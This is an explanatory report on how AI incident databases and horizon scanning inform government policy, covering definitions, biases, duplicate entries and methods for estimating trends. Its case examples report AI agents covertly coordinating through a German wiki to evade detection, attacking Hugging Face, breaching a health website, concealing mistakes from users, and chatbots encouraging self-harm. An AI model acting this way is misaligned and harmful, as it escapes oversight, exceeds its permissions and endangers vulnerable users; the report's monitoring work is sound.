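# AI incident reporting and horizon scanning as inputs to government policy: what they can and cannot reveal

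## The kinds of early information governments have about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) incident reporting means recording events in which AI systems cause or nearly cause harm. Horizon scanning is the organised search for early signs of developments that may later matter to policy. Governments use both to learn about new AI risks and capabilities, much as aviation authorities use crash investigations and medicines regulators use reports of side effects.

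Officials have to act before good statistics exist. A health ministry deciding whether to let AI agents (systems that take actions over many steps to complete a task) renew prescriptions would want to know how many dangerous errors they make per thousand prescriptions. It is more likely to have a few news stories, a supplier's assurances and the concerns of some experts.

Companies hold much of the evidence that would help. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) describes them as the parties best placed to catalogue AI failures, because they have the engineers and know how their systems operate, but also as the most reluctant, because a written account of harm can end up in a lawsuit. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database (AIID), a human-edited public catalogue that draws mainly on news reports. Companies do not see everything either, and some harms come to light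 only when the person affected complains. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Most policy documents use "AI incident" to mean an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance involving AI that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm, but luck or a safeguard prevented it.

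The first two definitions follow the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich democracies. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists the harms that count: injury or harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Harm to health includes psychological harm, and training a model on proprietary material could qualify as a harm before anyone has used the model. Near misses are classed as hazards.

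Other catalogues define incidents differently. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the AIID's current rules, which define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. According to wording quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, the independent repository AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) requires a sudden event that becomes public, amounts to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and causes or could cause harm.

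In a hypothetical case, a clinic uses an AI agent to renew prescriptions, and the agent orders ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner. A pharmacist notices the unusual dose, phones the clinic and refuses to fill the order. The clinic switches the agent off for a week, and the local newspaper reports what happened.

Under the OECD definitions, this is a hazard, and probably a serious one, since the patient could have died. For the AIID it is an incident, because Atherton and McGregor count near harms, in which the system set off a chain of events that could readily have caused harm and something outside the system broke the chain. One of their examples is a bank employee who stops a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning fraudster. AIAAIC would probably also call it an incident, because the story is public, the clinic lost a week's use of the agent, and potential harm is enough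 to qualify.

Now suppose a dose limit in the agent's own software had blocked the order. The AIID's editors would usually not count that as a near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The OECD wording has no such rule, so the event could still be a hazard. The AIID classification is harder if the clinic employs a pharmacist to check every order the agent writes, and the pharmacist blocked this one. The AIID guide allows an "AI system" to include human operators and workflows, so an editor could argue that the pharmacist is part of the system and the safeguard was internal, though another careful editor might disagree.

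The effect on counts can be large. Suppose the same fault occurred 100 times and newspapers covered every case. Software blocked 80 of the orders, outside pharmacists caught 18, and two patients took the tablets and bled. Under the OECD definitions, that would be two incidents and up to 98 hazards. An AIID editor who opened a separate record for each qualifying event would have 20 incidents. A minister who asked how many incidents the agent had caused could correctly be told two or 20. If no newspaper had covered the cases, AIAAIC's definition would exclude them all and the AIID would have no public document to work from. The OECD definition would still apply, but the OECD's own monitor uses news reports and would find none of the cases.

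Hazards are also a much looser category than near misses, because a plan can count as a hazard before anything has gone wrong. The OECD monitor includes an article about self-driving and robotics systems because, according to an automated note, their coming deployment in Europe could plausibly lead to incidents. The AIID files potential harms separately as "issues" and normally leaves forecasts and speculative scenarios out of its incident records. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) expected to harmonise "issues" with the OECD's "hazards", but the guide of October 2026 still uses "issues".

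*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025 and adopted a working definition that includes near misses. Laws that require companies to report incidents add their own, narrower categories.

### Four sources of information

Public incident databases are the easiest source to consult. Their material comes mostly from journalists, but also from courts, researchers and members of the public who submit cases. Editors decide what qualifies for the AIID, and AIAAIC is also compiled by hand. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) puts AIAAIC's holdings at more than 1,500 incidents and issues, drawn from an estimated 10,000 or more media, research, legal and other reports. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor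 (AIM) instead collects and classifies news articles automatically. The three databases overlap, and some projects reuse others' records. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes the MIT AI Incident Tracker as relabelling AIID entries under its own categories. A pattern that appears in both the AIID and the MIT tracker is therefore only one piece of evidence.

Reports to authorities come from the companies that develop or run AI systems. A regulator or emergency agency receives and assesses them, and the public sees only what that agency chooses or is required to publish. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require companies to report the most serious events. These reports can contain information that journalists never get, such as system logs. McGregor complained in June 2026 that the infrastructure for collecting, analysing and distributing them at scale did not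 yet exist.

Open-source monitoring means collecting and analysing publicly accessible data, such as social media posts, shared chatbot transcripts and site logs, to detect events that no one has formally reported. Users supply the material, mostly without meaning to inform a government. Researchers search and filter it, and officials usually see the results when the researchers publish or brief them. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) proposed the method for detecting scheming, the covert pursuit by an AI system of goals that its developer or user did not intend. The paper argued that news-based databases favour novel, emotive or visibly damaging stories, and that a report can take days, weeks or months to enter one. News outlets are unlikely to cover an agent that conceals a mistake from its user if there is no victim or lawsuit.

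Horizon scanning draws on research papers, company announcements, expert interviews and forecasts, including weak signals whose meaning is still unclear. Analysts inside government, or contractors and institutes working for it, sort the material and judge what might matter. They write mainly for officials, although some units publish their findings. Horizon scanning depends more on analysts' judgement than the other three sources of early information do, because it concerns things that may never happen.

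### Five questions a policymaker may ask

"Has this ever happened?" is the easiest question to answer, since one well-documented case is enough for a yes. A database entry can point to such a case but doesn't prove it. Atherton and McGregor state that the AIID records publicly documented allegations and does not independently adjudicate every factual claim, so an official who needs a firm yes has to read the documents behind the entry. None of the sources can establish a firm no, because a search would also find nothing if the event had happened but gone unreported.

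Estimating how often a type of AI incident happens requires a count of events and a measure of how much people used the system. Judging whether the problem is getting worse requires both measures over time. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that a raw count mixes how readily people notice and report incidents, how much the system is used (exposure), and how often harm occurs for a given amount of use. An increase in any of these can raise the count.

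Explaining why an incident happened requires knowing what the user asked, what the system did, which permissions it had, and what the company had recently changed. News reports seldom give that much detail. *The Agent Incident Registry* compared AIM, AIAAIC and the MIT tracker and found that none of them requires an entry for the mechanism by which an AI agent failed, though a record may describe it in prose.

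The question of what may come next is different, because no archive can record a new kind of event before it first happens. Near misses help because they show ways AI could cause harm that safeguards or luck have so far prevented. Beyond near misses, officials depend on informed guesses about where the technology is going.

The table sets out what each source could contribute if it worked as intended.

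| Source | Has this ever happened? | How often? | Is it getting worse? | Why did it happen? | What may come next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public databases | Well suited, for events that reach the public | Poorly suited: unknown share of events, no usage figures | Only with corrections for reporting and use | Sometimes, when a court or investigator publishes details | Limited: past patterns, near misses and hazards |
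| Reports to authorities | Well suited, for events the law covers | Suited, if companies detect and report most cases and supply usage figures | Suited, if the rules also stay stable | Best suited: the company holds the logs | Limited, unless near misses are reportable |
| Open-source monitoring | Well suited, for behaviour that users notice and post | Poorly suited: posting habits unknown | Only with corrections for posting and use | Partly: a transcript contains the behaviour but rarely its cause | Some value: odd behaviour may surface before harm |
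| Horizon scanning | Only in passing | Unsuited | Unsuited | Unsuited | Best suited, with wide uncertainty |

On paper, reports to authorities do best on three of the five questions, but their entries also carry the most conditions. Each of those three answers depends on companies finding the event, recognising it as reportable and describing it candidly. This is a reason to keep the public sources going even where reporting is compulsory. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends government support for third-party databases partly so that officials can check industry reports against them.

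### From aviation to the OECD framework

The people who built the first AI incident collections used aviation as a model. US law requires the aviation industry to report accidents and incidents, and investigators turn the findings into changes in equipment and training. The AI Incident Database attributes part of an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970 to this practice. AI statistics mostly lack a comparable denominator. Aviation's terms also differ from those used for AI. An aviation "accident" involves death, serious injury or substantial damage, and an "incident" is a lesser event that affected or could have affected safety, so aviation "incidents" include much of what the OECD would class as AI hazards. A second model was the US Food and Drug Administration's collection of adverse drug reaction reports. A third was cybersecurity's shared catalogue of software vulnerabilities,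 which gives each flaw one identifier that companies, researchers and governments all use.

McGregor began work on what became the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018, at first with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together. Because AI had no equivalent of the aviation reporting duty, the founders collected incidents that the press and researchers had already covered. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* therefore says its contents should be treated as "public incidents" rather than as everything known to have occurred. AIAAIC started separately in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The AIID opened in November 2020, and McGregor's paper introducing it followed in 2021. By 2025 the database held more than 1,200 incidents and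 near misses, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Governments joined this work through the OECD, which set up an expert group on AI incidents in January 2023. The OECD published its definitions in May 2024, after more than 18 months of discussion and a review of over 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. The definitions set out five levels of severity: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. Each country may decide how many of these levels to cover.

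Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) then proposed a common reporting format in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They started with 88 possible items from the AIID, AIM, an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems and an OECD portal on product recalls. They kept the 10 items that appeared in at least three of these four sources and added 19 to fill gaps. Seven of the 29 items are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the event, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. Anyone may submit a report, from a regulator to an affected user, and countries may make more items mandatory.

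The mandatory list is deliberately short to make reporting easy, but a report can meet the minimum without giving a date, a country, the name of the AI system or the name of its developer. None of the 29 items records how many people used the system; the closest is an optional choice between pilot, narrow, broad and widespread deployment. A regulator that required only the minimum would learn that something had happened and roughly how bad it was, but would need more information to work out a rate or trace a cause.

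Perset and colleagues planned to test the format in practice by opening AIM to outside submissions. McGregor, the AIID's founder, had hoped for a wider exchange of data, but wrote in June 2026, eight years in, that companies and governments had not become regular contributors to a shared pool of incident records. Voluntary projects still do most of the reporting, as *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* observes, and they rely largely on the news.

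## Public incident databases and what gets into them

Public incident databases draw on much the same news but process it differently. This is a large part of why the OECD's automated monitor (AIM) has about eleven times as many entries as the human-edited AIID.

### From article to entry

An AIID record starts when someone submits a document, usually a news article, through a web form. By spring 2026 the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, and according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of them, or about five-sixths. Some contributors set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to search foreign-language sources, but most submit articles they happen to come across, so the material depends heavily on what they read.

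An editor then decides whether the document describes an incident. Atherton and McGregor give editors five tests: there must be a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. An event fails the causal test if the same harm would probably have happened without the AI, as when a company gathers employee data for an AI programme and exposes it through an ordinary access-control mistake. Editors also normally leave out benchmark failures, service outages with no serious consequences, and demonstrations of security flaws that nobody has exploited.

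Next the editor checks whether the event already has a record. In the AIID, a "report" is a source document and an "incident" is the editors' short account of an event, so one incident can have many reports. For example, if a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the editor adds the regulator's notice to the existing record. For a new event, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, tags the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved, and chooses a date. Editors prefer the day the harm happened and use the article's publication date only as a last resort. One record concerns an emergency bankruptcy motion from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained AI-generated legal errors. Under the guide, editors handling such cases use the filing date and do not guess which company's AI the lawyers used.

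Adding incidents is slow work. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 new incidents between May and July 2026, or about 1.6 a day. Incident numbers had reached at least 1,668 by the autumn, though there are probably slightly fewer live records because editors retire duplicates.

AIM grows more than ten times as fast, and its published method includes no human review of entries. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that AIM draws on Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those on the same story into "events". About 1,000 events a day have AI-related tags. A small large language model (LLM, the type of AI behind chatbots) discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a bigger LLM sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

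So far the models have used only Event Registry's summary of each event. They now classify each article from its text, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards. Another LLM then uses three articles from highly ranked outlets to write the title, the summary and details such as country, severity and type of harm. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and an LLM judges whether the new event belongs with any of them. Articles can join an event for four days after Event Registry first registers it. Later articles are likely to become a separate entry.

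The methodology page for the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) gives its yield as about 10 entries a day in one place and 30 in another. AIM listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026, up from 17,991 six weeks earlier, an increase of about 22 a day. The automated notes on recent entries also mention categories, such as "beneficial use", that the published method does not describe, so an analyst cannot be sure which version of the process produced a given label.

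The AIAAIC Repository resembles the AIID in that people compile it by hand. A slow harm that nobody has publicised would not meet its definition. The repository held more than 1,500 incidents and issues in 2024, and the current total is probably higher.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses an LLM to relabel the AIID's records, 1,600 of them according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the model processes each incident in two separate requests. It first summarises the reports, lists the harms and assigns categories of risk and cause. It then rates the severity of ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy, using only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong ratings.

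Spot checks in 2025 suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. Several models did as well as the experts on severity, but the experts agreed only weakly with each other. Before they discussed the cases, their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Ten incidents is a small sample, but if two experts can read the same documents and differ this much about how bad an event was, a chart of "severe AI incidents" depends heavily on who or what did the rating.

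### Six filters between a harm and a record

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes a funnel of six filters, all of which an incident must pass to enter a database. Multiplying the six pass rates gives the recording probability, the chance that an incident ends up in the database. The paper gives no pass rates, so those below are only illustrative.

They compare 1,000 fatal crashes involving self-driving cars with 1,000 cases of a credit-scoring model unfairly penalising applicants from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

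| Filter | What has to happen | Credit: pass rate | Credit: cases left | Crash: pass rate | Crash: cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can tell that harm occurred | 0.80 | 800 | 0.95 | 950 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises AI as a cause | 0.50 | 400 | 0.90 | 855 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | 0.70 | 280 | 0.95 | 812 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 0.30 | 84 | 0.80 | 650 |
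| Capture | The database picks up the report | 0.50 | 42 | 0.90 | 585 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 0.90 | 38 | 0.95 | 556 |

About 4% of the credit cases and 56% of the crashes end up on record, so the database would contain roughly 15 crashes for every unfair credit decision, although both happened equally often. Most of the individual rates for the credit cases look unremarkable, but multiplying the six together gives a low total. An applicant refused a loan may well not know that software was involved, and the lender has little reason to publicise it.

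Better editing could recover only some of the missing cases, because the people who run a database control just the last two filters, capture and scope. If they found and accepted every published report, the number of credit cases on record would rise from 38 to 84. A law that raised the disclosure rate from 0.3 to 0.6 would by itself increase the number almost as much, to 76.

Officials need some independent evidence on the rates to estimate the true number of cases from the records. With the rates in the table, 38 records imply 1,000 cases. If the disclosure rate were actually 0.1, the same 38 records would imply about 3,000.

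### Whose harms get recorded

Atherton and McGregor expect the AI Incident Database (AIID) to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. They expect it to under-represent harms to marginalised groups, and harms that occur inside private organisations or during ordinary administration. Users can check some of this on the AIID's *Apps and Summaries* page, which includes a tool that shows how many reports each outlet supplied.

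AIM is probably less geographically skewed because it ranks news outlets within their own countries. Its ten entries dated 10 November 2026 came from nine countries, including Serbia, Türkiye and Bulgaria.

Publicity affects which incidents enter the AIID. Going by the tracker's automated labels, the MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that someone caused about half of the incidents intentionally, that only 2% happened before the AI system was in use, and that the most common purpose of the systems involved was making deepfake videos. Deepfake videos may not be the most common way AI hurts people, however. A deepfake of a politician works only if many people see it, so it will almost certainly be noticed. A failure during a company's internal testing happens out of public view, and the AIID's editors would normally exclude it even if they heard about it, unless it had consequences outside the test.

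Officials who want to know about one policy area also have to find the relevant records. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched AIM and the AIID for harms to workers. AIM has a field for affected groups, and selecting "workers" in the United States from January 2023 to the start of August 2024 returned 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports. The AIID had no such filter, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents it held at the time and searched the articles for seven terms, such as "hiring", "scheduling" and "worker death". After reading the 126 incidents that matched, Ledford judged 57 to be about AI's effects on labour.

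The search terms alone returned more irrelevant incidents than relevant ones. Some terms worked much better than others. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were about labour, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were. A keyword search also cannot find an incident whose articles describe the harm in other words.

Comparing AIM's 600 incidents with AIID's 57 in a briefing would be misleading. The AIM search covered one country and 19 months, while the AIID search covered the whole database, so matching their scope would probably widen the gap. But AIM marked 35% of its worker incidents as future threats (70% in arts, entertainment and recreation), while Ledford left speculative harms out of the AIID set. AIM also replaced its classification method three months after the study's data were downloaded, so the same search might give a different total today. The study is better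 evidence of how the databases label incidents than of how often AI harms workers.

### Duplicates, wrong dates and composite entries

In May and June 2026, AI agents from OpenAI made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki and apparently used it to coordinate with each other. Nobody noticed until late August, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026). The AI Incident Database (AIID) has one record of this, *DSEWiki*, which dates the incident to 24 May 2026 and includes three reports.

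The OECD's AIM has at least three entries for the same event, a reported takeover of a German wiki by OpenAI agents. The summary in *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dates the start to May 2023. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* dates the takeover to spring 2024. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* gives no date and adds an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That attack already had its own entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026).

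An LLM wrote all these summaries. It may have gotten the years wrong because news articles said "in May" or "this spring", and it supplied a year from its training data. The entries also differ in ways that would affect statistics. Two list the general public as the affected group and reputational damage as the only harm, while the one that includes Hugging Face lists businesses and adds economic harm. The OECD warns users that it does not verify the information in AIM.

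The four-day window makes duplicates likely when a story keeps developing. In November 2026, Australia announced an AI safety regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June. AIM logged the announcement as an incident dated 10 November. If the breach already had an entry, it is now counted twice. Under the AIID's rules, the announcement would be attached to the original record as a response.

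Other entries do not describe harmful events. Of the ten dated 10 November, four were hazards in which nothing had yet gone wrong: Microsoft's lobbying against a US ban on Chinese data-centre components, Western concern about China's automated ports, a Bulgarian ombudsman's objection to a draft law, and a forecast that AI could cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years. An entry's label can also contradict its summary. The summary of an entry about Hyderabad describes hackers using AI agents to commit significant financial fraud, but the automated note below it classifies the event as a hazard on the grounds that no harm has occurred yet.

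Cleaning the data can change which database appears to contain more cases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* searched the 2025 entries in AIM and the AIID for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. AIM had 77 matching entries, but removing duplicates and general stories about the problem left only three individual cases. The AIID had 12 matching entries, six of which were individual cases.

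The other six AIID entries were three safety tests of chatbots and three composite entries, which each cover many cases. One composite entry drew on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. Another concerned chatbot characters that promoted suicide and other harms on several platforms. When the researchers had an LLM estimate how many cases each entry represented, the total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025, nearly all from those two entries. The AIID therefore held 6, 12 or more than 10,000 cases, depending on what one counts.

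Entries that combine many separate harms are hard to avoid. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families, and some of their children ended up in foster care. Editors can record the scandal as one incident or record an incident for each family. A single record hides the scale, but separate records would require far more editors and details that journalists seldom publish. The scandal's start date is also unclear because nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use.

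The October 2026 edition of the AIID's guide is stricter about studies that report a pattern without identifiable events. Editors should now file these as issues, which might keep something like the OpenAI statement out of the incident count. The guide does allow one record for a whole disinformation campaign and another for a notable episode within it, and the same article can support both. This makes the episode easier to find, but anyone adding up incidents has to avoid counting it twice.

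### Estimating what is missing

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of animal populations they cannot count directly. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later check what share of a new catch has marks. Epidemiologists do the same with overlapping lists of patients, and in principle analysts could do it with incident databases.

Suppose database A lists 200 incidents of a certain type, database B lists 150, and 60 incidents appear in both. B has found 60 of A's 200 incidents, or 30%. If B finds 30% of all incidents, then its own 150 entries are 30% of the total, and the total is 500. As a formula:

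total ≈ (entries in A × entries in B) ÷ entries in both = 200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500

The two databases contain 290 different incidents between them (200 + 150 − 60), so about 210 would be missing from both.

The calculation assumes that being in A does not make an incident more likely to be in B, which is a poor assumption when both databases draw on the same news. Suppose there are 500 incidents, 100 famous and 400 obscure. Each database finds 90% of the famous ones and 10% of the obscure ones, so each has 130 entries. They share 81 famous incidents and 4 obscure ones, for a total of 85. The formula then gives 130 × 130 ÷ 85, or about 199. This estimate is about three-fifths too low because the large overlap makes both databases look far more complete than they are.

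The estimate also misses incidents that never reached the press. If journalists covered only half of all incidents, databases A and B could still have 200 and 150 entries with 60 in common, giving an estimate of 500 when the true total was 1,000. At best, comparing two news-based databases can show how many incidents the news covered.

Comparing the AIID with the MIT tracker would be the extreme case. Every tracker record would match one in the AIID, so the formula would return the AIID's total, as if no incidents were missing.

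Poor matching, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. If an analyst recognised only 40 of the 60 shared incidents, perhaps because one database had the wrong year, the estimate would rise from 500 to 750. Uncorrected duplicates can also raise it by making a list look longer than it is. An estimate from raw AIM data could therefore be too high or too low. With clean records from two news-based databases, the most likely error is an underestimate. A better comparison would pair one of these databases with a list that does not depend on journalists, such as crash reports that companies must file with a regulator.

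### What the records are good for

An estimate or simple count that is too low can still be useful as a minimum. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* treats the number of cases in a database as a hard lower bound on the true number. This works for clean records of established harm, but it would have been badly wrong for AIM's 77 entries on chatbots and self-harm. It could also fail for the AIID, since some of its allegations may turn out to be false.

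A minimum may also be far below the true number. The same paper used OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use to estimate that a chatbot responded badly to a suicidal user in about 4 million US conversations in 2025. That estimate depends on several assumptions, including that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's, but even if it is much too high, the true number would still be far above the handful of individual cases on record. By contrast, if the probability of a fatal crash being recorded really were about 56%, the true number of fatal crashes would be less than twice the recorded number.

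The databases are most useful for showing that something can happen. In November 2026 AIM logged the conviction of a man in the United Kingdom who had used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid to manipulate a company's share price. The case shows that criminals can use a chatbot this way, and a financial regulator should be able to learn from the court's records how the fraud worked.

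The AIID is particularly useful for this kind of detailed study because it keeps the source documents with each record, and its editors prefer to start from court filings, regulators' notices and official investigations where these exist. Legal errors are a good example. Under the guide, an invented citation counts as an incident once it enters consequential legal work, such as a court filing. By then there is usually a dated public document containing the error, an opposing lawyer with a reason to look for it, and a judge who may explain in writing what went wrong.

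## Telling growing danger from growing use or attention

Policymakers usually want to know whether a problem is getting worse, but a rising count of AI incidents cannot show this on its own. The Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical report, recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) presents these figures as accelerating harm and as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check it. However, wider use of AI or more news coverage could have produced the same rise without any change in how safe AI was.

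### Three ways a count can rise

For any one type of incident, the possible explanations multiply together:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × recording probability

Exposure could be the number of conversations with a chatbot or the miles a car has driven. The recording probability is the share of incidents that pass all six filters between a harm and a database entry.

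Suppose a database lists twice as many incidents of some type as it did a year earlier. In that year, use of the system tripled, and the chance that an incident was recorded rose by half because the press had become interested. Harm per use has then fallen to 2 ÷ (3 × 1.5) ≈ 0.44 of its earlier level. Total harm has still risen by a third, because 3 × 0.44 ≈ 1.33, so a minister who says the technology is getting safer and an opponent who says it is hurting more people could both be right.

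Suppose instead that the recording probability had halved, as it might if newspapers covered a familiar story less often. Harm per use would then be 2 ÷ (3 × 0.5) = 1.33 times its earlier level, so the same doubling of the count would mean that each use had become a third more dangerous.

A database that records only 4% of incidents will still show the right rate of growth if it records the same share each year. If that share changes, the measured growth rate will be wrong, and for most types of AI incident nobody measures the share. The same uncertainty applies to the growing number of social media posts about AI agents scheming against their users.

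The formula also assumes that each event produces at most one entry. If a database contains duplicates, as the OECD's automated monitor (AIM) does, the last term is the average number of entries per event, which can be more than one.

### Asking a narrower question

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* proposes a way to estimate these quantities separately. An analyst first writes a "monitoring question" with four parts: a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. In the paper's main example, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots, the opportunity is a user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the risk event is a response that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

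A question about teenagers, or about deaths rather than bad responses, would need different data, which might show a different trend.

The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two consecutive periods, using the best evidence available. The paper ranks evidence in four tiers:

1. An authoritative source gives the figure directly, as crash filings do.
2. The analyst combines several partial sources.
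3. Experts suggest a plausible range.
4. The analyst gives no estimate, because the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure, sets the confidence in the result. The directions of the two trends then determine the label:

| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
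| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

If the analyst cannot tell which way either trend is going, the question is "unclassifiable". The labels do not describe the size of a problem, so "mitigating" can apply to harm that is large and growing, provided that use is growing faster.

The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means the true value is 95% likely to lie between half the estimate and double it. A computer then draws many random sets of values from these ranges and counts how often each label comes up.

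### Chatbots and self-harm

No company publishes the number of harmful conversations, so the paper estimated it from partial sources. It started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered about 140 million in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025. It took 18% of these as the US share and used web traffic to scale the result up to cover other chatbots. It then applied OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

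Finally, it used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often chatbots responded badly. It assumed they did so 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.55 |

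The paper's label is "mitigating", with a weight of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". With the paper's inputs, harm per conversation falls in roughly 82% of the random draws and rises in about 14%. Because the direction differs between draws, the method then moves some of the weight to "unclassifiable", so the 58.6% is not the chance that chatbots became safer per conversation.

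The random draws behind these percentages also treat harm and exposure as independent, which is questionable because the paper calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses. If the number of users is wrong, both estimates are wrong by about the same proportion and the error mostly cancels. The result then depends mainly on the share of bad responses, and the evidence for that share comes almost entirely from OpenAI's tests.

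OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts and claims a 65–80% reduction in responses that fall short of the company's standards. The suicide and self-harm tests used deliberately challenging conversations. A chatbot that fails 60% of hard cases may fail a much smaller share of ordinary ones, so the totals of 2.4 and 4 million could be much too high. The trend would still be right if the tests exaggerated the problem equally in both years, but not if the new models had improved more on the tests than in real use.

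Some evidence suggests that the improvement was smaller than the paper assumed. The Decoder reported that the updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in 91% of suicide-related tests, up from 77% for the previous version, which is close to the paper's figures. But it also reported that outside experts who reviewed more than 1,800 responses found 39–52% fewer problematic answers from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. A fall from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction. If bad responses had fallen by only 39% from August 2025, the paper's monthly inputs would give about 5.6 million harmful conversations that year and a harmful share of about 0.47. That share is still below 0.60, but the improvement is only about half as large.

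The result depends less than it first appears on extending OpenAI's figures to other companies. OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, and Google had released no comparable data for Gemini by May 2026. But even if every other chatbot had kept giving bad responses 60% of the time, the overall share for 2025 would be about 43%, again below the 2024 level.

An average can still hide a group for whom things are getting worse. Most of the widely reported suicides linked to chatbots involved teenagers. Many teenagers use services such as Character.AI, whose characters tend to agree with users rather than challenge them. Character.AI's monthly users rose from 28 million to 45 million between 2024 and 2025. The paper has no separate figures for how its characters respond to suicidal users.

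Using calendar years also hides when the improvement happened. On the paper's assumptions, harm per conversation did not change until August 2025, and about 3.1 million of that year's 4 million harmful conversations took place before then. An analyst in July 2025 would have seen rapidly growing use and no improvement in safety.

Harm per conversation probably fell for ChatGPT's users, but the size of the drop is much less certain. The main evidence comes from the company that sells the product.

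### Deliberate misuse

The method is harder to apply to deliberate harm. Exposure to fraud or hacking means the number of attempts, including failed ones, and attackers do not publish that number. People who ignore a scam message rarely report it, and a company may never notice an attack that its defences stopped.

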